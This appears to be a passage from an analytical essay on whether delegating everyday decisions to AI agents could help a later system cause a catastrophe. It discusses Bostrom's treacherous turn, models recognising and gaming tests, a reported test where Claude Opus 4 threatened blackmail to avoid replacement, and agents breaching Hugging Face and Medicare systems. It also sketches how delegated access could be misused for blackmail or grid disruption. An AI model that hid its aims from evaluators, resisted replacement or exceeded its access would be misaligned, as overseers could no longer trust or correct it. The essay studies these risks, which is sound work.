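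A second study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), followed 29 more people for four weeks in the same model of car and found the same change in two of its three groups. Those two groups were more distracted when using Pilot Assist in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

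The researchers recruited the third group from people who did a lot of motorway driving, where the system works best. These drivers also had newer software, so the study can't show why they differed. Familiarity makes some people less attentive, but these drivers were inattentive from the start, just as Jones's participants followed an AI's advice without first seeing its record.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who had never used partial automation before and drove a Tesla for a month. They covered just over 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 warnings. The car displayed a reminder when it could not detect the driver's hands on the wheel. If the driver didn't respond, it sounded alarms and eventually slowed to a stop.

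Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while warnings that escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. They also looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of each reminder than at first.

A safety officer who counted only the escalated warnings would have thought that these drivers were becoming more careful. The number of interruptions in Claude Code could mislead in the same way, because neither count measures how closely people are watching. To measure that, Anthropic would need to plant errors in experienced users' ordinary work and see how many they caught.

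These studies involved few drivers and older cars, and IIHS acknowledges that it is hard to say how much the changes affected safety. But they do show that people can supervise a machine less even when supervising it is still formally their job. Some of the Volvo and Tesla drivers behaved as if they had moved to level 3 while they were still formally at level 2.

### Why people delegate without trusting

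Checking takes time, and people may reasonably skip it even if they think that the system makes mistakes. Suppose an action has probability *p* of being harmful, the harm would cost *L*, and a check has probability *d* of catching it. The check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of the check. Imagine that one action in 10,000 would do $1,000 of damage, and that a programmer catches 14% of harmful actions, about as many as Anthropic's testers did. Each check then prevents an average of 1.4 cents of damage. If her time is worth $60 an hour, a ten-second check costs about 17 cents, so she loses money by checking. If the damage would be $1 million, the same check prevents $14 of damage on average and is easily worth making.

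Her decision therefore depends on how much she could lose as well as how reliable she thinks the agent is. She may also ignore harm to other people. If the agent could do $1 million of damage but she would bear only $1,000 of it, she will still save money by skipping the check.

People can see the benefits of working faster. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, although they may differ from those who don't use it. One customer, Gusto, adopted the mode because its engineers were turning off the checks entirely to avoid constant permission requests. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission requests turned off.

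Companies can also get users to delegate more by changing a default setting. Users who do nothing can then give an agent more authority without ever considering whether to trust it with more. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. An automatic check now approves or blocks most actions, unless the user has chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

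This doesn't necessarily make her less safe. Anthropic says the automatic check caught far more of the dangerous commands than its testers did, and the company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. But the change moved the approval of ordinary actions from a person to software without anyone having to become more trusting first.

Employers have even more direct influence because they can require their staff to use AI. Shopify calls effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who would not adopt the tools, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines what happened at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests each engineer completed within a year.

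The company reached its target in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of human reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person left a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half.

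He and colleagues did not measure trust, so the reviewers may have come to trust AI more, but their workload could explain the change even if they didn't. The company also had to reverse a slightly smaller share of its changes than before, which is some evidence that it could reduce human review without a sudden fall in quality. However, this measure misses security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain later.

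The problem extends beyond one company. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August. The typical respondent spent six to ten hours a week reviewing code. Reviewing twice as much code with the same care would take 12 to 20 hours. Developers described tiredness, shallow reviews and skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviewing did not find it easier to keep up.

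These developers also gave the best evidence that people move their checking to where it matters. Of the 322 who answered questions about how their reviewing had changed, 71% said they now concentrated more on things like a program's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they put more effort into checking whether a change solved the right problem. In interviews, some said AI had freed them to do this by fixing small errors. But the growing amount of code was also forcing them to choose what to read, so people can direct their checking better while also checking less.

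Wu and colleagues cite surveys by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which the share of developers using AI agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, although the second survey was smaller. A few companies have gone much further than reducing review. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, requires people to review every change.

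Competition could push more companies towards StrongDM's approach. A firm that reviews all its code by hand will release new features more slowly than competitors that don't, and it will pay more for each one. Its managers might stop reviewing everything in order to keep up, even if they distrust agents. This pressure should be stronger where customers or strangers would bear much of the harm from a firm's failures than where the firm would bear all of it. The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Mandates like Shopify's show that managers want the benefits of AI quickly, but they may want them whatever their rivals do.

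### What this means for the worry

Trust contributes to delegation, but the evidence suggests that people would delegate a good deal without it. This helps explain how use of AI could grow while Americans' stated trust in it stayed flat or fell. Distrust alone would not reverse the trend, because a reviewer with twice as much code to read cannot check it as thoroughly as before just by being more suspicious. Her employer would have to hire more reviewers or accept less code.

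The same evidence also weakens the worry, because people who delegate mainly to save money or satisfy an employer might hand over just as much to an AGI without earlier practice. Everyday automation would still matter if it left behind arrangements that a later system could use immediately, such as default settings that let agents act without asking, or review teams too small to check the agents' work. The software company that He and colleagues studied already has some of these arrangements, and reversing them would take a deliberate decision and probably a lot of money.

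Most everyday decisions have not reached that point. Coding agents often get authority and access together, because an agent that can run any command on a programmer's computer can use much of what is on it. But a shopping agent with its own credit card may gain a lot of authority and still have access to very little.

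## Would trust earned by weaker systems pass to a stronger one, and should it?

The fourth step of the worry is that people will let a much more capable system use the permissions they gave to weaker ones. Companies already replace the models behind their services without asking customers to grant permissions again, so authority can pass to a new system whether or not anyone trusts it. A weaker system's good record is some reason to expect its successor to be competent, but a poor reason to expect it to behave well, because the successor might have aims its users do not share.

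### Bostrom's scenario

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a good record could mislead people. In a passage republished as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, AI gradually comes to run trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. It mostly works well, but occasionally a driverless truck hits oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the systems' poor judgment. Some people call for tighter regulation, and others want smarter systems that would make fewer such mistakes. Companies build the smarter systems, and accidents become less common.

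People conclude from these statistics, "The smarter the AI, the safer it is." A group of researchers develops a general AI in a closed test environment, where it behaves better as they make it more intelligent. Anyone who still objects is in a weak position, because earlier alarmists were wrong, large industries depend on AI, and researchers have worked towards this moment for most of a century. The group then releases the system, and it causes a disaster.

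The accidents in this story are warning incidents, but people respond by making AI more capable rather than delegating less to it. The counter-argument holds only if they respond with more caution.

Some people already reason much as Bostrom expected. The newsletter *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI* (2026) argues that good behaviour can be "a logical outcome of intelligence". It begins with a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 faced replacement at a fictional company and, in 96% of trials, threatened to expose an engineer's affair. It then presents Anthropic's follow-up research as very hopeful.

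### Which parts of the story need deception

Bostrom described a disaster he called the *treacherous turn*. An AI cooperates while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter, but once it is strong enough it starts, without warning, to reshape the world according to its own values.

Much of the story could happen without deception. Cars could really become safer as their software improved. People would be mistaken, though, to apply that lesson about errors of judgment to a system with different aims. Better judgment helps a car avoid crashes because that is already its goal, but it would make a system with a harmful goal more effective at achieving it.

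A system that already has aims its developers would reject must deceive them to pass their tests. It might behave well so that they keep it running and give it more power. Bostrom also describes a stranger possibility, in which an AI does not mind being shut down because it expects its developers to give their next system similar goals. It might then malfunction deliberately to convince them that they have learned something valuable, so that they trust their next design more.

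A treacherous turn could also follow years of honest good behaviour. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers and making money. When it becomes capable enough, it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make him happier. Its goal has stayed the same throughout. If it is already too powerful to stop when it works this out, it never has to hide anything.

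In a more ordinary case, a firm might tell an AI purchasing agent to cut costs. For two years the agent finds cheaper suppliers. The firm then upgrades to a more capable model that can also negotiate and end contracts, and the new model cancels the firm's fire insurance. This can happen without anyone deceiving the firm, because the good record came from a system that had fewer ways to cut costs.

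Good behaviour might also fail to carry over to new kinds of work. Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* calls this a "sharp left turn", in which an AI becomes capable in many new areas but the properties that kept it safe in the old ones do not extend to them. It distinguishes this from a treacherous turn, but a customer who gave the system access because of its past record would be exposed to both.

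### What a clean record proves

Even with no question of hidden aims, a clean record proves less than it may seem to. Suppose that a system has made *n* decisions without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the decisions are independent, the probability of such a record is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

We can ask how high *p* could be before a clean record would be surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For a service that makes 10 million decisions a day, it works out as follows:

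| Decisions so far without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this would allow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true number of failures could be zero in every row. A run of 10,000 decisions without a failure might satisfy most customers, but it cannot rule out 3,000 failures a day.

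Widespread use does produce long records quickly. A service making 10 million decisions a day would reach the table's last row in three days. Everyday automation could therefore provide excellent evidence about common mistakes if somebody notices them, which is far from certain for advice on careers or relationships.

The formula also assumes that future decisions will be like past ones. A shopper who has received 10,000 correct grocery orders has learned little about how the same agent would handle a mortgage. The formula further assumes that decisions are independent, which they aren't if they all come from copies of one model. The copies may share a flaw that appears only in a situation none of them has faced, such as a bank run or a forged instruction from a chief executive, and even a million ordinary decisions would not reveal it.

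Strictly speaking, the count goes back to zero when a company replaces the model. Customers can still learn something from the old model's record if the two models are similar, but they can't use the formula to work out how much.

### Why good behaviour may reveal nothing about aims

Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a probability after new evidence, shows why a record can be worthless as evidence of aims. Call a system "unsafe" if it would seriously harm people once it was strong enough to get away with it. Let *u* be the probability that a system is unsafe before anyone has watched it work. Let *a* be the probability that an unsafe system would produce a clean record, and *b* the probability that a safe one would. After a clean record, the probability that the system is unsafe is

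(*u* × *a*) / (*u* × *a* + (1 − *u*) × *b*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *u* is 10%. If both kinds of system are certain to behave well for now, *a* and *b* are both 1, so the answer is also 10%, and another million decisions without misbehavior would not change it.

The result is very different if unsafe systems sometimes give themselves away. Suppose an unsafe system would do so in one decision in 1,000, while a safe one would never do anything suspicious. An unsafe system would then have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions undetected, and a clean record of that length would lower the probability that the system is unsafe from 10% to about 4%. After 10,000 clean decisions, the probability would be about 1 in 200,000.

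People would not know which kind of unsafe system they might have. If they started with a 5% chance that it was clumsy and unsafe, a 5% chance that it was patient and unsafe, and a 90% chance that it was safe, a long clean record would almost rule out the clumsy one. The chance of a patient one would rise slightly, to about 5.3% (5/95), and a longer record would not lower it.

Even without deception, *a* would be 1 for Bostrom's sponsor-pleasing AI, because it too would have behaved well while it was weak.

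One objection to Bostrom's view is that it makes suspicion impossible to refute, since any AI now in use could be hiding its aims. This is a real weakness, but it doesn't justify suspecting every machine equally. A spam filter cannot plan, so the probability that it is hiding its aims is negligible to begin with. Nor is a clean record evidence that a system *is* unsafe. To learn the aims of a system that can plan, people need evidence other than its record.

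The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought unsafe systems would probably be clumsy. In a 2016 argument quoted on the Alignment Forum, he said that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. Others have called this the "sordid stumble". If Goertzel is right, *a* is well below 1, and a good record deserves a lot of weight.

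The difficulty with his argument is that a system might pass without a web of lies, just by doing its job, which it has reason to do anyway. According to a post on the Alignment Forum, many tasks reward greater capability, but relatively few reward having exactly the goals a human has. Training could therefore make a system very capable before it had fully acquired human values.

### How a replacement inherits permissions

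Companies often move customers to new models, whatever the old model's record proves about the new one. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o from its cloud service and automatically upgraded customers' Standard deployments to GPT-5.1. According to the notice quoted in *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*, customers who had selected automatic upgrading would receive this upgrade, and GPT-5.1 would become the official replacement on 9 March.

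Imagine that one of these customers was a shop with a program that read complaints by email, sent each one to the model, and carried out whatever the model recommended. The program had the mailbox password and could issue refunds up to a set limit. After the upgrade, the password still works and the limit is the same, so GPT-5.1 gets the authority the shop gave to GPT-4o without anyone there having to decide that it should.

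They could have made that decision. Microsoft gives at least 60 days' notice of such a retirement and generally lets customers test the replacement from about 90 days before it. Customers can refuse automatic upgrades, but their service then stops working when Microsoft retires the old model. Those who pay for reserved capacity must always move to the new model themselves.

ChatGPT's users get less say. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, when the company retired models in February and March 2026, it moved existing conversations to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. It also moved custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that people have set up for particular jobs. In June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026), conversations that had used GPT-5.2 continued on GPT-5.5.

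On 7 October, OpenAI began moving ordinary chats to GPT-6. Americans could already connect ChatGPT to their bank accounts and credit reports to get financial advice. The announcement of GPT-6 in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) included no request to renew those connections. A week earlier, the company had introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. A user connects a dot to apps and defines what it may do on its own. If OpenAI later replaces the model behind dots as it replaced GPT-4o, the new model could begin work with the permissions people chose for the old one.

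Some companies require customers to switch models themselves. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Make, a service that links apps into automatic workflows, warned users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. It told them to choose a supported model and suggested Sonnet 4.6 in place of Sonnet 4.

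This is a new but limited decision. The user picks a model from a list, probably in a hurry if the workflow has already stopped, and leaves the rest of the workflow unchanged. OpenAI (2026) similarly told users of Codex, its coding agent, to replace GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Terra in their custom agents and scheduled tasks by 31 August. A user could do that by changing a name in a settings file, without checking what the agent was allowed to do.

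These cases show how permissions pass from one model to the next, but not that any harm followed, since the newer models may well have been safer than the ones they replaced. A very advanced system might also arrive as a separate product that needed its own permissions. But a company whose customers have already connected their accounts to one product would have a strong commercial reason to put its best model in that product.

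### Would problems show early?

One reply to Bostrom is that AI improves in small steps. If each model closely resembles the last, developers should see bad aims emerging while the systems are still weak enough to correct. It would then be fairly safe for each model to inherit its predecessor's permissions.

His critics find support for this in how AI has developed. Bostrom imagined narrow systems in cars and weapons, followed by a general one that left a closed laboratory. Instead, companies released general-purpose chatbots to the public early and improved them repeatedly. The chatbots mostly did what people asked, and there was little sign that they were cooperating only until they could take power. The critics argue that people should now expect the problem to be easier than Bostrom's scenario suggested, though they do not claim that very capable systems are bound to be safe.

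Bostrom's defenders answered that early chatbots were a poor test because they were bad at pursuing long-term goals, so they could have gained little by hiding any. Bostrom had also allowed for an AI that sincerely helps people until it becomes capable enough to find a better way to achieve its goals.

That answer is weaker now that companies sell agents for ongoing work. If agents keep accepting correction as they grow steadily more capable over several years, the critics' case will grow stronger. Some signs already point the other way. A model that resorts to blackmail in a test is misbehaving openly, which is roughly what Goertzel expected of unsafe systems.

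So far, Bostrom has been right that some people would take improvement as proof of safety, but wrong about the order in which AI would develop. His main claim is about systems strong enough to overpower human opposition, and no such systems exist to test it on.

Customers can also face a large change when developers improve their models in small steps. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as its replacement. A firm that kept the old model until then and followed the recommendation would have gone through more than three years of changes in a day. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, partly so that customers can test the replacement, but they may not use the time to do so.

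### Can tests reveal what a record cannot?

Besides looking at how earlier models behaved, developers put a new model in situations where it could misbehave, such as the fictional company in the blackmail test. Such a test can provide evidence about the model's aims if an unsafe model would behave differently in it from a safe one. But an unsafe model that recognised the test might behave as well as a safe one.

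Current models are good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the interaction was meant to get a practical task done or to measure the model's performance. A model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

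The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. If that pattern continues, developers will find it hardest to disguise tests from their newest models, which most need testing.

The study measured how well models can spot a test when asked directly, not whether they notice tests unprompted or change their behaviour when they do. Li and colleagues regard the scores as a rough upper limit, since a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it otherwise. That holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The examples of real use came from public sources, so they may differ from how companies' own customers use the models.

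There is separate evidence that models sometimes notice they are being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI for deceptive behaviour, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in some sets. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned suspecting a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

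Tests can still be useful if a model recognises only some of them. An unsafe model that recognised 90% of tests and misbehaved in the rest would have about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of passing 20 independent tests, and about a 0.5% chance of passing 50. Developers who ran enough tests would almost certainly catch it.

A more careful model could avoid this by behaving well whenever it had any doubt about whether it was being tested. It would then pass every test except those it confidently mistook for real use. It would also behave well in most real use, which would benefit its users in the meantime, but the developers would be back at 10%. The tests, like a clean record, would therefore help rule out an impulsive system but not a patient one.

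One way developers can improve on this is to make tests more realistic. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that this did not remove every clue that the conversation was a test. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, traces of the model that had written the original conversation still affected how test-like the conversation seemed.

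The other way is to look inside the model. Researchers have found patterns of internal activity that indicate whether a model is treating a situation as a test. In several studies that Li and colleagues cite, changing these patterns also changed how safely the model behaved. This is worrying because some good test results therefore depend partly on the model recognising the test. But developers can also suppress that recognition and see how the model behaves without it. An unsafe system that would pass an ordinary test might fail this one, so the result could count as evidence about the system's aims.

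Outsiders generally cannot do this with the most advanced commercial models, because developers do not give them access to the models' internal workings. A shop deciding whether GPT-5.1 should issue refunds must rely on the developer's tests and on its own experience.

### Would users start afresh with each release?

Users might protect themselves by not trusting each new model until it has proved reliable, but they would have to know that the model had changed. OpenAI did publish a notice that older chats would run on equivalents of GPT-5.5 and that outputs might differ. But *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, a June 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, complained that the old model had vanished with no warning inside the product, and objected to "the abrupt loss of continuity" in long conversations. One complaint is slight evidence, but this user clearly did not regard the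 two models as interchangeable.

Jones and colleagues found that people usually deferred to an AI adviser before it had any track record. If users treat a new model the same way, ignoring its predecessor's record would do little to protect them. They would also need to check the new model's work and review its permissions. A business could do this by giving each replacement a low spending limit until its staff had tested it.

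## How could wide delegation help a later system cause a catastrophe?

The claim that wider access makes catastrophe more likely is most convincing for agents that can act in people's accounts without asking, particularly if millions of people use the same agent. It is much weaker for advice and ordinary software, which account for most of the everyday decisions people have automated so far. A very capable AI might also get the access it needed without anyone's permission, in which case earlier delegation would make little difference.

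### Four ways to choose a dentist

Gooen gave choosing a dentist as an example of a decision people might stop making. Suppose a woman who has just moved to a new town wants software to help her choose one.

She could use an online directory that lists the dentists who take her insurance, nearest first. The directory follows fixed rules, so it can't develop aims of its own, and it stores only her postcode and insurer. If a dangerous AI later took control of it, the AI could put a bad dentist at the top of her list but do little else to her. Gooen pointed out that much decision automation could be traditional software like this, to which the worry hardly applies.

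Someone with a toothache could describe it and her budget to a chatbot and take its suggestion. The chatbot can't book anything, but it has some private information about her and can influence what she does. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that even a chatbot limited to conversation can come to act through its user as she loses the habit of doubting its advice. A developer might check before launch that no single answer could do much harm, but that check becomes less reliable as users question the answers less. Even so, a dangerous chatbot could do harm only if she or somebody else acted on what it said.

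An AI agent that books and pays for someone's medical appointments needs access to their calendar, email, insurance number and payment card. If a more capable model later inherits those permissions, it can spend that person's money and send emails in their name while they are asleep. This could be very bad for them, but criminals already break into individual accounts every day without causing a catastrophe for society.

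Suppose that 100 million people use the same agent. It does no more for each of them than it would for a single user, but a dangerous model behind it would have access to 100 million people's calendars, inboxes and cards. If each customer lets it spend $100 without approval, it could in principle spend $10 billion in total.

| How she chooses | What a dangerous later system could gain | What would still stand in its way |
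|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule directory | Control over the order of a list | She chooses, books and pays |
| Chatbot's suggestion | Some private data and some influence over her | She has to act on the advice |
| Agent that books and pays | Her accounts and some of her money | Her spending limit and her bank's fraud checks |
| One agent shared by 100 million people | The same access to all of them at once | The operator's controls, and fraud checks at many banks |

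The worry is therefore mainly about agents with accounts and permission to make payments, especially agents that many people share. Few people had given an agent this access by late 2026.

### What access from everyday life is worth

Even 100 million bad fillings from poorly chosen dentists would not be a catastrophe, which is a good reason not to worry much about AI making poor everyday choices. But a low-stakes decision may still require valuable access. An agent needs a payment card and a home address to order groceries, whereas a chatbot can advise someone on heart surgery without access to anything.

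A dangerous system could use the money to rent computers to run more copies of itself, or to hire people for physical work. Email accounts would let it send instructions that seemed to come from someone's boss. With enough private data, it could look for people to bribe or blackmail, such as an engineer at a power company who has gambling debts.

The most direct route to physical harm is control of machines, which an agent that only books dental appointments does not have. Most everyday machines are not very dangerous individually, but large numbers of them could be if one agent controlled them all. If 10 million homes each let the same agent control a one-kilowatt heater, the agent could add or remove 10 gigawatts of demand at once, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. A sudden change of that size could black out a large area.

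Society would probably recover from a blackout or the theft of $10 billion, so everyday access would contribute to a catastrophe mainly by helping an AI prepare for something worse or by making the AI harder to shut down. Access to a few critical systems might matter much more. For example, an AI with authority over a military command network could do more harm than one that controls the grocery budgets of a million households.

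### Would a dangerous system need permission?

An AI that was much better than people at hacking and persuasion might get all of this on its own. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Agents have also reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. Most of the known cases from 2026 happened while developers were testing or training agents, not because households had delegated decisions to them.

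These incidents weaken the worry, because they show that agents can reach important systems without anyone first trusting them to run errands. How much this matters depends on how often a dangerous system would succeed by itself. Let *q* be the chance that it would get the access it needed unaided, and let *h* be the chance that people's existing permissions would supply that access if its own efforts failed. Wide delegation raises its overall chance from *q* to

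*q* + (1 − *q*) × *h*.

Suppose *h* is 50%. A system with a 20% chance of breaking in unaided would then have a 60% chance of getting what it needed, while a system with a 90% chance would rise only to 95%. Delegation therefore adds most to the danger from systems that are capable enough to cause a catastrophe but not capable enough to break in almost anywhere. If AI improves gradually, the first dangerous systems could be like this.

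Authorizing an agent to act for its owner can also make misuse harder to notice. A break-in may set off an alarm, but a payment from an agent that normally pays its owner's bills looks routine. This could give a dangerous system more time to act undetected, even if it could eventually have stolen the same access.

Gooen's comparison with the internet supports the view that everyday delegation adds relatively little to the world's exposure to AI. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could reach it because it was online, like most banks, hospitals and power companies. Much of that exposure therefore came with the internet, decades before agents could handle everyday tasks. But delegation can give an agent access that an internet connection alone does not. A stranger online can reach a bank's login page, while an agent that handles someone's banking can also log in to her account.

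The other half of his comparison fits less well. The internet helped people learn about AI safety by letting strangers exchange ideas, as St. Jules did when he asked his question on an internet forum, but an agent that books dental appointments doesn't do this. If everyday automation does reduce the risk, it must do so another way, such as by improving people's decisions or showing them how AI fails. Gooen's guess that the internet was a good tradeoff also doesn't settle St. Jules's question, because a technology can be worth having and still make a catastrophe more likely.

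### Many decisions, one model

Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* when many people or organisations rely on the same algorithm. *Monoculture* comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field of identical plants.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan used a mathematical model of hiring to show that competing firms can make worse hires overall when they share an algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgment. If one firm overlooks a good candidate, a rival that judges independently may still hire her, but a rival using the same algorithm is likely to overlook her too.

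Using models from different companies may not prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

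Shared errors can concentrate mistakes that would otherwise be spread over many days into a rare disaster. Suppose 100 million people each have an agent book something every day, and each booking has a one in 1,000 chance of going seriously wrong. If the mistakes are independent, about 100,000 people will have a problem each day. If one shared flaw causes every mistake, all 100 million people will have a problem on about one day in 1,000, and nobody will on the other days.

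Most real cases lie between these extremes. For *N* bookings, each with probability *p* of going wrong, the standard deviation of the number of mistakes, which measures how much it varies from day to day, is

√(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two bookings' mistakes. With no correlation, the standard deviation here is about 316 people. With a correlation of just 1%, it is about 316,000. The average is still 100,000 in both cases, so a company that reported only its average error rate would hide the difference.

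Banks and dental practices can sort out 100,000 mistakes in a day, but not 100 million. Ordinary software can also cause this kind of failure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. Most of the computers were working again within days, and the update, which had no aims, did nothing to stop people repairing the damage.

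A shared model with dangerous aims would be worse, because its copies might all wait for the same moment to act and then resist repair. But sharing one model also has safety advantages, because researchers can concentrate on testing it and its developer can fix every copy at once.

Suppose each model has a 1% chance of being dangerous. If everyone uses one model, there is a 1% chance that a dangerous model has all the access. If people are split equally among 50 models with independent risks, there is about a 39% chance that at least one is dangerous (1 − 0.99^50), but each model has only 2% of the access. Using many models is safer if a catastrophe would require most of the access, but more dangerous if 2% would be enough. It also helps less if the models share flaws, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest they often do.

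### Fewer people who could refuse

Harmful plans often need the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even a dictatorship's security forces consist of people who can question or ignore orders. Similarly, a bank clerk may query a strange transfer, and an engineer may decline to switch off a safety system.

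Suppose that a plan needs *k* people, each of whom has a probability *r* of refusing, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the plan goes ahead with probability

(1 − *r*)^*k*.

If each person has a 5% chance of refusing, a plan that needs 50 people has about an 8% chance of going ahead. If AI replaces 45 of them and always complies, the chance rises to 77%. Real people don't decide independently, since they may all be afraid of the same boss, so the true difference could be smaller.

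AI can also refuse, since developers train models to turn down harmful requests, and a model may do so more reliably than a clerk who is afraid of losing her job. This could make it harder for a criminal or a dictator to carry out a plan, unless he can retrain or replace the model. But such training offers no protection if the model itself is the danger. Copies of one model are also likely to make the same choice, so 45 of them might provide little more protection than one. Kulveit and colleagues warn that some governments may prefer AI because it won't challenge them out of personal conviction, as a human official might.

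Household automation removes few of the people who could stop a catastrophe, since everyday decisions such as choosing a dentist give nobody the power to block a coup. Someone who pays her own bills may notice a fraudulent charge, though, and a receptionist may wonder why a hundred strangers have booked appointments for the same minute. If the patients' agents deal directly with the practices' agents, there may be nobody to notice either problem. But whether people keep their jobs in banks, armies, laboratories and power stations matters much more to the risk of catastrophe.

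### Losing the ability to do without AI

People can switch off a system they suspect only if they can manage without it. For example, a government might think an AI could cause $100 billion of damage. If switching it off would cost $1 billion, the government should do so once it thinks there is a 1% chance of the damage. If businesses have become so dependent on the AI that switching it off would cost $50 billion, the government would need to be 50% sure, and by then it might be too late.

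Wide delegation could make a later system harder to do without, partly because people could forget how to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera on a flexible tube to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. From then on, a random schedule determined which days the AI was on. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without it. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each clinic after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the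 system.

The 19 doctors were highly experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before they had AI to 22.4% afterwards. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). It remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than before they had it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

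We can't tell from the random schedule whether AI caused the fall, because the main comparison was between two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which gave the clinics room for more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may search less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took. The clinics with the highest detection rates before AI also had the largest falls, as we would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

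van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that appeared under the same title, accepted the result but disputed its meaning. When a tool reliably does part of a job, they argued, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as making sure they see the whole bowel wall. They called this "skill reallocation" and considered it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommended regular work with the AI switched off, and separate checks on how well doctors perform with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

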